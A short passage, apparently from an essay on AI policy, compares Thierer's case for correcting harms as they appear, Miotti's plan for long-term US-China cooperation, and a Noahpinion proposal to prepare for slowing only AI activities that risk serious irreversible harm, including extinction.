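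Thierer allows exceptions to his rule for harms that are immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, so the two disagree more about evidence than about principle. Extinction is plainly irreversible and catastrophic, but researchers disagree widely about whether the threat is immediate and well enough supported by evidence. Correcting problems as they appear works well for biased hiring software or unreliable medical advice, but it fails if the first serious error kills everyone. None of Thierer's historical examples involves an error of that kind.

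Miotti's plan is open to most of the objections above. It needs China and the United States to cooperate for two decades, during which algorithms would keep improving and many people would die of diseases that AI might have cured. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests that governments prepare for a narrower approach, which would slow only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm. Even supporters of this approach aren't certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, partly because governments might do it badly. They want governments to prepare now because their preferred way of slowing down would be impossible without preparation.
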